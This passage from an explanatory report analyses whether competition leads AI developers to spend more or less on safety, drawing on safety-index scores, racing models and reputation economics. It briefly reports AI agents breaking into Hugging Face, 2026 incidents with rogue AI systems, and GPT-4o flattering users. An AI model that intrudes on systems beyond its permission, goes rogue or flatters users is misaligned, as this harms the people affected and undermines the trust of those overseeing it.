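But the relationship does not hold among the largest companies. The three whose groups are worth more than $1 trillion average 1.33, while Anthropic and OpenAI average 2.47. Apple, also worth more than $1 trillion, came last in the study of the White House commitments. The scores fit the second measure of size better, since Anthropic and OpenAI score far higher than the four smaller developers that have their own valuations. However, that comparison leaves out Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud, and its result depends mostly on two companies.

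The judgment-proof problem doesn't explain the pattern well. It implies that companies with the most to lose should do better on the worst risks, yet Meta and xAI got the same F for existential safety as Mistral. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, both in the lowest band, got a C- for current harms, while Meta got a D- and xAI an F. The experts may have set the standard for existential safety so high that companies with real differences all got an F. Even so, having a wealthy parent company was clearly not enough to earn a good grade.

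Comparing each company with its earlier self is a slightly better test, because much of its history and character stays the same as it grows. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times its revenue a year earlier, but it got a C+ in both the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions of the index. OpenAI fell from C+ to C over the same period. Anthropic also led the index before it overtook OpenAI in value, so its higher value can't explain its lead. The Future of Life Institute also says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally.

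A developer's grade could stay the same even if its safety spending rose sharply. The experts graded companies against a fixed standard, and a developer might have to spend more each year just to keep up with the risks of more capable models. The index also omits some of the most expensive work. The institute acknowledges that it could not assess what companies spend on protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it, and Anthropic delayed its next model partly to improve that protection.

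### Other explanations for the scores

Willingness to disclose predicts the scores better than size does. The five companies that answered the survey have the five highest scores, which would happen by chance only 1 time in 126. The method partly explains this, because the answers gave the experts more evidence and completing the survey is itself one of the indicators. xAI answered in earlier editions but not this time, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. The missing answers are probably not the only reason, since the institute also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. Disclosure is also not entirely separate from safety effort, because a careful company has more to report and may be more willing to answer.

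The five companies above the $500 billion line are all American and the four below it are Chinese or French, so this comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of country. Country can't be the only cause of the differences in score, since the American companies' scores range from 0.65 to 2.66. Regulation doesn't fully explain the scores either, as Mistral came last despite the EU's relatively strict rules. The institute tried to be fair to Chinese companies by giving the experts a summary of Chinese regulation, which relies less on each company publishing its own policies.

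The same four companies are also known mainly for open-weight models. A developer that releases its weights loses much of its ability to monitor use or stop people from removing safeguards, and one of the indicators is whether a company prevents such removal. Open weights could therefore lower a score directly, whatever the company's size. Meta is a partial exception, since it released its Llama models openly for years and still scored higher than all four. But Meta also has far more money than they do, so we can't tell from its score whether money or open weights matters.

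A founding mission could explain why Anthropic leads. Dario Amodei had run a safety team at OpenAI before he and several colleagues left in 2020 after disagreements over how to build AI. Mowshowitz notes that a special class of share lets the founders largely control Anthropic indefinitely, which should help them protect that mission from other shareholders. Early in 2026, the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons, and President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. Anthropic appears to have given up revenue on principle, and it did so before it became the more valuable company.

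OpenAI began as a non-profit, so the two highest scorers both started with a mission beyond profit. But Elon Musk had warned about the dangers of AI for years before he founded xAI, which got an F. A mission may matter only when the people in charge keep funding it, and that funding is hard to measure separately from the safety work it is supposed to explain.

Nine companies are too few to distinguish between these explanations. A model of the scores that included size, mission, open weights, country and disclosure would have to estimate six numbers, including the constant, from nine observations. Even if size is tested alone, its correlation with the scores has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. A study of nine companies would detect a substantial true correlation of 0.5 only about a quarter of the time.

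The institute selected the nine companies mainly because they had highly capable models, but it also wanted at least one company from each of three continents, and it kept DeepSeek although its model was no longer among the ten most capable. As a result, some of the smaller companies had less capable models, which may have needed less safety work. A low score would then partly reflect weaker models rather than a small company's reluctance to spend.

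## When does competition lead developers to spend less on safety?

A developer that spends another month on testing may lose customers to a rival that releases first. Since 2013, several researchers have modeled this race to the bottom mathematically. In all their models, competition can make developers less careful, and the size of the effect depends mainly on what the winner gains and what the rivals know about each other.

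### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions reduce a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

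A team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all have chosen the same *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of watching a rival win is worth *se* on average, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at

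*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose *s* = 0.5 and five teams choose *s* = 0.2.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* = 1:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
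|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity make a disaster more likely in every row. Teams are also safest when they know nothing about each other's capability or their own, a result that Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e* (up to a maximum of 1), where *Δ* is its lead over the second team, so it takes fewer precautions when a rival is close behind.

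Adding teams can sometimes lower the risk of disaster. When *µ* = 5, capability matters much more than cutting corners. If *e* is also 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks here, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

The model simplifies heavily by assuming that each team chooses its safety level once and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Real systems can do harm before any team has won, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

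### Racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Safety makes AGI less likely to lead to catastrophe, but delays AGI's arrival.

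When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger part of them into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value to them of achieving AGI changes from positive to negative, but they race anyway.

UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, quotes Wioletta Dziuda as saying that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins", because a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they had taken part. This reasoning could explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while investing billions in it. It also gives them a selfish reason to support industry-wide rules, which would reduce the pressure on each of them to keep up.

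A toy model shows how firms can end up in this position. It is an illustration, and much simpler than the researchers' own model. Each of *n* firms puts a share *x_i* of its effort into speed and the rest into safety. Its chance of winning is *x_i*/*X*, where *X* is the sum of all the firms' shares. If it wins, a disaster follows with probability *x_i*. A safe win is worth *V* to the winner, while a disaster costs every firm *L*, whoever caused it. Firm *i*'s expected payoff is

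(*x_i*/*X*)(1 − *x_i*)*V* − *L*(*x_1*² + … + *x_n*²)/*X*,

where the second part is *L* times the overall chance of disaster. In equilibrium, no firm can gain by changing its share slightly while the others keep theirs. Setting the derivative of the payoff to zero, and then giving every firm the same share *x*, leads to

(*n* − 1)*V* − (2*n* − 1)*Vx* − *nLx* = 0,

and therefore

*x* = (*n* − 1)*V* / [(2*n* − 1)*V* + *nL*].

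All firms have the same *x*, so it is also the overall chance of disaster. With *V* = *L* = 1, the results are:

| Number of firms | Chance of disaster | Expected payoff for each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 28.6% | −0.14 |
| 10 | 31.0% | −0.24 |

The critical number of firms here is three. With five firms, each expects to lose 0.14, but a firm that left the race would expect to lose 0.27. The other four would settle at a 27.3 per cent chance of disaster, and the firm that left would still face that risk, with no chance of the prize.

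All five firms would do much better if each put only 1 per cent of its effort into speed. One of them would still win, almost nothing would go wrong, and each could expect a gain of 0.19. But a firm that secretly raised its share to 10 per cent would win 71 per cent of the time and expect a gain of 0.57, so an agreement based on trust alone would be hard to keep.

A firm can benefit from publicly committing to caution if this makes its rivals slow down, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find in their model. Suppose one of the three firms in the toy model commits to a speed of 20 per cent instead of the equilibrium 25 per cent. The other two respond by slowing to 24 per cent, the chance of disaster falls to 22.8 per cent, and the cautious firm's expected payoff rises from zero to 0.007. If the firm commits to 10 per cent instead, its rivals slow only to 22 per cent. The chance of disaster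 falls further, to 19.8 per cent, but the cautious firm's expected payoff drops to -0.03, while each rival's rises to 0.12.

The toy model covers only how firms divide their effort, so it can't show the effect of giving them more resources. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses once the number of firms passes the critical number. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then put more into both safety and capability. When there are too many firms, extra resources make a catastrophe more likely. A plausible reason is that a firm that values the prize will use extra resources to protect it, whereas a firm that races only because others do will use them to get ahead. A government that restricted access to computing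 power could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on how many developers were competing.

### Does a worse disaster deter anyone?

In the toy model, firms are more careful when they would lose more from a disaster. With three firms, raising the loss *L* from 1 to 10 reduces the chance of disaster from 25 per cent to 5.7 per cent. A larger prize makes firms less careful. Doubling the prize *V* while *L* stays at 1 raises the chance to 30.8 per cent and moves the break-even point from three firms to four.

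*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic, concluding that the size of the catastrophe does not deter developers from racing. The catastrophe appears in every player's payoff, so it cancels out when each decides whether to deploy now or later.

The two results differ because a firm in the toy model makes a disaster less likely by slowing down. But if a developer believes that somebody else will build the dangerous system at the same time and with the same care, it expects its own restraint to change only who gets the profits. This belief can therefore cancel the effect of even a very large *L*.

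In *AI races*, an unpublished paper, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that companies are unlikely to race to very low levels of safety, because other options would be better for all of them, such as choosing at random who drops out or agreeing to publish their safety research. The toy model partly supports him. However many firms there are, the chance of disaster stays below one third when *V* = *L*, and below one half even if a disaster takes nothing from the firms except the prize. In this model, a firm that puts everything into speed is certain to cause a disaster if it wins. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, safety can fall to almost zero, because when *µ* is tiny, the smallest cut in precautions decides who wins. However, even a one in three chance of disaster would be terrible, and companies may fail to reach an agreement that would benefit them all.

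### Releasing too early, or letting a rival go first

The models so far are about who builds a system first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models when companies release what they have built. Two firms each have a product that is unsafe with probability *λ*. In the first of two periods, a firm can either release its product or test it privately and decide in the second period whether to release it. Tests detect an unsafe product with probability *β* and never identify a safe one as unsafe.

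A firm with the market to itself earns 1 per period from a safe product. If the product is unsafe, the firm pays *L* in liability and then withdraws it. If both firms release at once, they split the market and any liability. A firm that releases a safe product alone in the first period keeps a share *k* of the market, more than half, when the other arrives. The parameter *ρ* measures how far the two products share the same flaws. AI developers use similar methods, so a flaw in one company's model may well exist in another's.

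Choi and colleagues start with perfect tests and assume that an early release loses money on average in the first period. Waiting would then remove the risk completely, and the firms' combined profit is highest if both wait. Each is nevertheless tempted by the advantage of going first, which is worth

*E_p* = *δ*(1 − *λ*)(1 − *λ* + *ρλ*)(*k* − ½),

where *δ* is the weight on second-period profits. If *E_p* is larger than the expected first-period loss, both firms release early whatever they expect the other to do. If it is between half the loss and the whole loss, a firm waits when it expects its rival to wait and releases when it expects its rival to release. Choi and colleagues call the second kind of early release a race driven by FOMO, or fear of missing out.

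The payoffs in the table are calculated from their formulas with *L* = *δ* = 1. The other values are illustrative. The first two columns are based on perfect tests, a 55 per cent chance that a product is unsafe, and an 80 per cent market share for the firm that goes first. The last column is based on tests that catch 75 per cent of unsafe products, a 60 per cent chance that a product is unsafe, and a 60 per cent market share for the firm that goes first.

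| A firm's expected payoff if… | Same flaws, perfect tests | Independent flaws, perfect tests | Same flaws, weaker tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| both wait | 0.225 | 0.349 | 0.069 |
| both release early | 0.175 | 0.299 | 0.100 |
| it releases early and its rival waits | 0.260 | 0.310 | 0.040 |
| it waits and its rival releases early | 0.090 | 0.288 | 0.160 |
| **Result** | Both release early | Both wait or both release early | Both wait |

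In the first column, a firm does better by releasing early, whether its rival waits (0.260 against 0.225) or also releases early (0.175 against 0.090). Both firms therefore release early and end up worse off than if both had waited (0.175 against 0.225), even though they had tests that would have caught every unsafe product.

If the flaws in their products are independent, a firm would rather wait if its rival does. Shared flaws make the race worse because a firm with a safe product knows its rival's product is safe too, so it is certain to face a competitor in the second period, when a head start is valuable. With independent flaws, the rival's product has a fair chance of failing and leaving the firm with the whole market.

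The last column shows the opposite problem. The firms would earn more if both released early, because real use reveals flaws that the tests miss. But each prefers to wait and learn from the other's mistakes, so neither releases early. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry.

Early release is too rare only from the firms' point of view. Choi and colleagues find that if an unsafe product would do great harm to the public, society is best off when nobody releases early, as long as the second period does not count too heavily. A company that waits for its rival to make the mistakes may then serve the public interest without intending to.

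How competition distorts firms' decisions also depends on how dangerous the technology is. As the danger (*λ*) rises, firms first race, then wait too long for each other to move, and finally hold back as they would if they were cooperating. Competition does the most damage when a product is risky enough to need testing but safe enough for a company to gamble on.

Two of the assumptions matter a great deal for frontier AI. The first is that firms that release together each pay only half the liability, which is partly why they fear missing out. If two unsafe models did twice as much harm as one, a developer would have less reason to follow its rival. The second is that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does any more damage, which a developer can't do once it has published a model's weights.

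### How much does the winner take?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) shows how sensitive the results are to the value of going first, which matters in all these models. In its model, three developers choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Faster research ends the period sooner but makes a catastrophe more likely, and a catastrophe at one developer destroys the value of all three.

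In Gan's model, one developer wins a commercial prize, and each month of head start over a rival multiplies a developer's odds of beating that rival by *e^κ*, where *e* is about 2.718. In the main case, *κ* is 0.075, so a developer that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55 per cent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 per cent if all three are level.

A developer in this model accepts another month of delay if the month reduces the total hazard by enough. Under a rule that binds everyone, it needs to reduce the hazard by only *r* = 0.25 per cent, the monthly cost of waiting for future profits. For one of *N* racing developers, the required reduction is

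*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three developers and *π* = 0.5, this comes to about 8.3 per cent, or 33 times as much. The first term is larger than *r* because each developer counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. The second term, which accounts for most of the total, is there because a developer that waits gives its rivals a better chance of the prize.

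| How strongly speed affects who wins the prize | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 55 months | 12% |
| Half as strongly as in the main case | 29 months | 49% |
| Main case | 18 months | 75% |
| Twice as strongly | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule for all three developers | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose *κ* so that racing developers would match that scenario, so these figures aren't forecasts. The table does show that developers would slow down considerably without any agreement if being first mattered half as much.

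It is hard to know how much being first matters in practice. Choi and colleagues list several advantages for an early leader. Its users supply data for improving the next model, its own AI can help build that model, and customers may not want to leave an AI agent that has learned their habits. RAND describes a wider disagreement about AGI. Some people expect rivals to catch up by investing and copying, as they did with earlier technologies, while others think a leader could stay ahead permanently.

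Recent experience suggests that developers don't keep a lead for long. Kahn noted that Anthropic's customers can easily switch, and Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were little more than four months behind the leading models. Releasing first might therefore bring only a few months of extra sales, which would make spending less on safety much less attractive.

A company that believes AGI will bring lasting dominance will race for it even if the belief is wrong. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is mainly about countries, argues that racers may overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes their opponents more likely to race too. If that also applies to companies, they race partly because they overestimate what they would gain, and evidence that leads don't last might reduce the pressure to race.

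### Does safety have to slow a developer down?

Most of these models assume that developers must give up speed to improve safety. This assumption is often wrong for safety that customers notice, which also makes an AI system more useful to the developer's own engineers. It is more plausible for safeguards that protect third parties. Even for these, the main drawback may be delay, since Wilson estimates that pre-release tests are cheap, but postponing a release by several weeks might not be.

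Gan fixes safety research at 5 per cent of computing power, so racing does not change the share that developers spend on safety. It only reduces the time their safety researchers have to learn how to control the next model. A pause is therefore useful only to the extent that developers use it for safety work. Without such learning, delay would only prolong the public's exposure to dangerous systems, and even a rule that applied to every developer would not slow development.

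Gan also shows that developers can respond to a safety improvement by going faster, which cancels part of the benefit. Suppose safety research became 25 per cent more productive. If developers kept to the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But racing developers would move more computing power into capability research, and the chance would fall only to 66 per cent. Similarly, if every developer had to use 25 per cent of its computing power for safety instead of 5, developers would raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 per cent by taking computing power away from serving customers. The chance of catastrophe would still be 53.6 per cent.

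In Gan's model, competing developers' safety budgets can rise fivefold while the race between them remains extremely dangerous. Growing budgets are therefore not good evidence that a race has ended. The time between finishing a model and releasing it may be better evidence.

In *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups had only days to test OpenAI's newest models, when they had previously had months. Competitive pressure could explain the change, but OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, so shorter testing was not necessarily worse. To judge whether it was, outsiders would need to know which tests the company dropped and what the faster ones missed.

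### Weaker promises to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a dangerous model. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to Armstrong and colleagues' result that, when teams know everyone's capability, the leader takes precautions in proportion to its lead.

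OpenAI similarly said in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the experts behind the AI Safety Index found similar changes at Google DeepMind and Meta. They called the retreat "moving the goalposts" and thought it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Axios also notes that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and that several of the experts share its concerns. This may affect how serious they consider the changes, but it is easy to check whether a company has changed a published policy.

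Competition isn't the only possible explanation. A promise to stop at some dangerous level of capability is easy to keep while that level is far away. It becomes harder to keep as models improve, and even a developer with no rivals might regret having made it. The best evidence that competition played a part is the wording of the new policies, in which Anthropic and OpenAI both tied their precautions to what other companies do. That evidence isn't conclusive, because a company that wanted more revenue could blame its rivals to make its decision look more respectable.

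A safety commitment that depends on what rivals do could in principle make everyone safer. If every developer committed to pause whenever the others did, one developer's pause could lead the others to pause too. But a clause that merely lets a company relax its precautions when rivals relax theirs can only spread carelessness.

A developer can also weaken a promise without spending less on safety. Anthropic paused some of its training later that year, which was more cautious than its policy required.

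### Do the 2026 pauses contradict the models?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause in AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so", and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

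Fudenberg and Koh study two rival firms developing a dangerous technology. Each can stop permanently, but the danger ends only when both have stopped. Once the danger is high enough, each firm prefers to stop if the other does, but neither wants to stop alone. If each could immediately see that the other had stopped, both would stop by a certain point, because a firm that stopped there would know its rival was about to follow. If firms take a long time to learn that their rival has stopped, stopping first achieves little, and both may keep developing until disaster strikes.

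Trust between firms also matters. In the version of the model that Fudenberg and Koh use to study trust, the race always ends in disaster if each firm thinks its rival is probably the type that never stops. With moderate trust, the firms may stop immediately or never. With high trust, they are very unlikely to race forever.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes races more dangerous, whereas Fudenberg and Koh found that it can end them, but the two findings concern different kinds of information. A developer has a reason to hurry if it knows a rival is close behind, and a reason to stop if it knows the rival has stopped. Public benchmark scores give developers plenty of information about how close their rivals are. Information about whether a rival has stopped is much scarcer, because outsiders can't easily confirm that a company has paused its training.

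In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training after that year's incidents with rogue AI systems, even though neither had a binding agreement with its competitors. This looks like evidence against a race to the bottom on safety.

Even in a model of an intense race, however, a short pause only slightly reduces a developer's chance of winning. In Gan's main case, a two-week delay like one of OpenAI's would lower a developer's chance of the prize from 33.3 to about 32.5 per cent. A developer could easily accept that to avoid another embarrassing incident, then go back to racing. The reduction would be larger if being first mattered more than Gan assumes. OpenAI also could not be sure at the start how long it would have to hold back its largest training run.

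The incidents had also changed what developers knew. In Choi and colleagues' model, firms stop releasing a product early once they think it is dangerous enough, even if they are still competing. If AI models share flaws, one company's accident is also a warning to the others. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore have paused because they had learned more about the risk, while still competing just as hard.

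The evidence against the models would be stronger if a developer paused for many months while a rival was close behind and nothing had recently gone wrong. Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next model by at least six weeks is closer to that case, since by Amodei's account no incident prompted it. On Gan's assumptions, though, a six-week delay would lower the company's chance of winning the prize by only about 2.4 percentage points.

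## When does competition lead developers to spend more on safety?

Competition can also make developers more careful, because customers who are unhappy with one model can switch to another. In 2025, users complained that an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter them too much. Sam Altman admitted the problem and promised fixes, some of them the same day, although no law required it. People who favor relying on the market expect customer pressure to make developers fix any failure that customers notice, and to work faster than a regulator could.

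### Why a good reputation is worth protecting

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what would keep a company honest if nobody could take it to court. In their model, buyers can't judge a product's quality until they have used it, so a company can promise high quality, deliver something cheap and keep the difference. But buyers who have been cheated tell the others, and then nobody trusts the company to sell them anything they can't check before buying.

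The threat of losing customers isn't enough to keep a company honest if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making a good product. The company then makes no profit on honest sales, so it loses nothing when customers leave and does better to cheat once. Buyers who understand this won't pay for high quality, so the market supplies only the minimum. To stay honest, the company needs to charge enough above cost that its future sales are worth more than the gain from cheating.

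Suppose an honest company earns a profit of *π* every year and discounts future profits at an annual rate *r*. If it cheats, it earns *G* for one year and nothing afterwards. Honesty pays if

*π*/*r* > *G*/(1 + *r*).

If *π* is $1 billion and *r* is 10 per cent, cheating would have to bring in more than $11 billion in a single year to be worthwhile.

Klein and Leffler argue that rivals will struggle to undercut the premium because buyers will distrust a price too low to give the seller a reason to be honest. New companies therefore compete by spending on things they would lose along with their reputation, such as advertising and a brand, which act as a kind of collateral. Even people who insist that all aspirin is the same seem to pay for a brand when quality matters more. Generic products had 7 per cent of the American market for ordinary aspirin at the time, but only 1 per cent of the market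 for children's aspirin.

Several features of frontier AI should strengthen developers' incentive to spend on safety. Businesses pay for models continuously, so they can stop buying soon after a failure. A fast-growing developer has more future sales to lose than a stagnant one. A failure can also reduce sales of a company's other products if customers blame the whole brand, which could make Google more careful with its Gemini models than a company that sells only AI models.

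When customers can easily switch developers, they can leave a careless one. But easy switching also pushes prices down, and a developer with thin profits has less to lose when customers leave. Competition therefore encourages quality most when customers have alternatives and good developers still earn a healthy profit.

The incentive to protect a reputation also disappears if everyone knows when a company will make its last sale. The company has no reason to deliver quality on that sale, so buyers won't trust it then. That removes its reason to be honest on the sale before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier sale. A developer that expected AGI to end ordinary competition on a known date would be in a similar position. If the date is uncertain, reputation can still keep companies honest.

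Klein and Leffler assume that all buyers soon learn about cheating. A small extension of their model shows how much depends on this. Suppose that cutting corners earns *G* every year until customers find out, which happens with probability *d* each year. Cutting corners is then worth *G*/(*r* + *d*), and it pays if

*G* > *π*(1 + *d*/*r*).

The table again uses an honest profit of $1 billion a year and a discount rate of 10 per cent.

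| Chance each year that customers find out | Extra annual profit needed to make cutting corners pay |
|---|---|
| 100% | $10 billion |
| 10% | $1 billion |
| 1% | $100 million |
| 0.1% | $10 million |

A model that invents drug doses for a hospital belongs near the top of the table. One that lacks safeguards against helping people make pathogens probably belongs near the bottom, because customers may never learn of the flaw unless someone uses the model for an attack and investigators trace the attack to the developer. Even then, customers might stay with the developer.

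### Competition among the businesses that use AI

Nikita Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models competition among businesses that buy AI from a single provider. Suppose the businesses are travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers' questions. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a fine, but the provider isn't directly harmed.

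The companies make their decisions in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on making the model safer.
2. Each firm negotiates a fee with the provider for access to the model.
3. Each firm decides how much extra safety work to do on its own version.
4. The firms decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

Suppose travel agencies sell holidays through chatbots, and a chatbot causes more accidents as its agency sells more. Making the chatbot safer then lowers the expected cost of each sale. An agency with lower costs can sell more holidays, partly by taking customers from other agencies. Those customers add to the agency's profit but not to the industry's total sales. Each agency therefore invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit.

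The table applies Tsoy's formulas to firms with moderately similar products (*γ* = 0.5), assuming that doubling safety work halves the cost of avoidable accidents (*β* = 1). It treats the provider's own safety work as fixed and scales the firms' safety work so that 100 is the level each of two competing firms would choose.

| Number of firms | Safety level that firms choose | Best level for industry profit | Best level for profit and consumers' benefit |
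|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 | 115 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 | 86 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 | 65 |

With ten firms, each firm's product is twice as safe as it would be if the firms cooperated in choosing a safety level. But it is a third less safe than with two firms, because each firm sells less and so gains less from making its product safer. Competition therefore raises safety here only relative to cooperation among the same firms, and adding competitors can lower it. The last column omits the harm that accidents do directly to consumers.

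The provider may still invest too little. It pays for its safety work first and negotiates its fees afterwards, so it receives only part of the value it creates. Suppose it charges a subscription and gets half of that value. If *ρ*, which measures how well its work carries over to the firms' own uses, is 0.5, it invests only a quarter of what would be best for the industry. The firms would gain by jointly paying for more safety work, but each negotiates alone.

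Tsoy finds that moving part of the existing liability for accidents from the firms to the provider would not change safety or anyone's profits, because the provider would charge higher fees.

The model is useful for thinking about everyday failures such as toxic answers and unqualified advice, but it explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The competition in it is also among the provider's customers, not frontier developers. An appendix sketches a market with several providers, where competition lowers fees but doesn't change safety investment. However, the sketch gives no advantage to the provider that releases first, an assumption central to most racing models, so we can't use it to judge whether competition makes OpenAI and Anthropic more careful.

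### The race to the top

Anthropic's argument is mainly about how developers influence each other. In a post about the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, Anthropic (2026) explains that it hoped announcing the first version would start a race to the top, in which other developers would introduce similar policies. Those policies could then become voluntary standards or shape future laws.

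The plan also requires Anthropic to compete at the frontier, because other developers could easily ignore a small laboratory with excellent safeguards but no customers. Amodei has argued that a company that is both competitive and safe strongly influences the rest of the industry.

In *Two Anthropics*, a personal blog post, Dubach sees a contradiction in this, because rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic once it threatens their revenue. That conclusion seems hasty, because a developer that is losing business customers to Anthropic has a good reason to copy whatever those customers like, though not the safeguards they don't care about.

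Some kinds of restraint, such as delaying a release, are much harder for rivals to copy than a published policy. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, partly because it didn't want to start a race. He thought the delay had "real commercial consequences". OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway. Competitors can't copy a delay they don't know about, and if they do know about it, they may just see an opportunity.

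Anthropic considers its first two and a half years with the policy a partial success. To meet its own standard, it built better classifiers (programs that check what users ask and what the model answers) to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Some other companies then introduced similar classifiers against biological weapons. Anthropic had also hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, this would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it mostly didn't. Once its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. The company also concluded that a single developer might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards without help from others.

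The new policy, which dropped the pledge to pause, contains a promise that could help a race to the top. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it can do so at a comparable cost and has strong evidence that they are more effective. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

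If several developers made this promise, one company's improvement would spread to the others. But a promise to match others gives no company a reason to improve first. The condition about cost also lets a company decline the most expensive safeguards, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will copy the weakened pledges and leave out the new reports and public goals that Anthropic added to compensate.

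Other developers show some signs of catching up. The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, ahead of Anthropic, because OpenAI runs a wider range of tests and works with varied outside testers. A race to the top should produce changes of leader like this. Anthropic still leads the other five areas. Meta also rose from sixth place to fourth overall, though partly because xAI fell from fourth.

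### How safety frameworks spread

The spread of safety frameworks is the best available test of the argument that competition can lead developers to spend more on safety, because the dates are public and rivals clearly adopted frameworks similar to the one Anthropic had published. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, so the idea came from outside the competing companies.

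| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes the first version of its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its framework; days later, 16 companies promise at the AI Seoul Summit to publish one |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft and Amazon publish theirs before the next summit, in Paris |
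| December 2025 | METR counts 12 companies with a published framework |

Rivalry explains OpenAI's decision to publish a framework fairly well. OpenAI published within three months after Anthropic did, before any government had gotten companies to promise to publish one. But it had also signed the White House commitments that summer, so it was already under some government pressure. Google DeepMind's decision is harder to interpret because it published eight months after Anthropic, just before a summit at which governments wanted companies to commit to publishing such frameworks.

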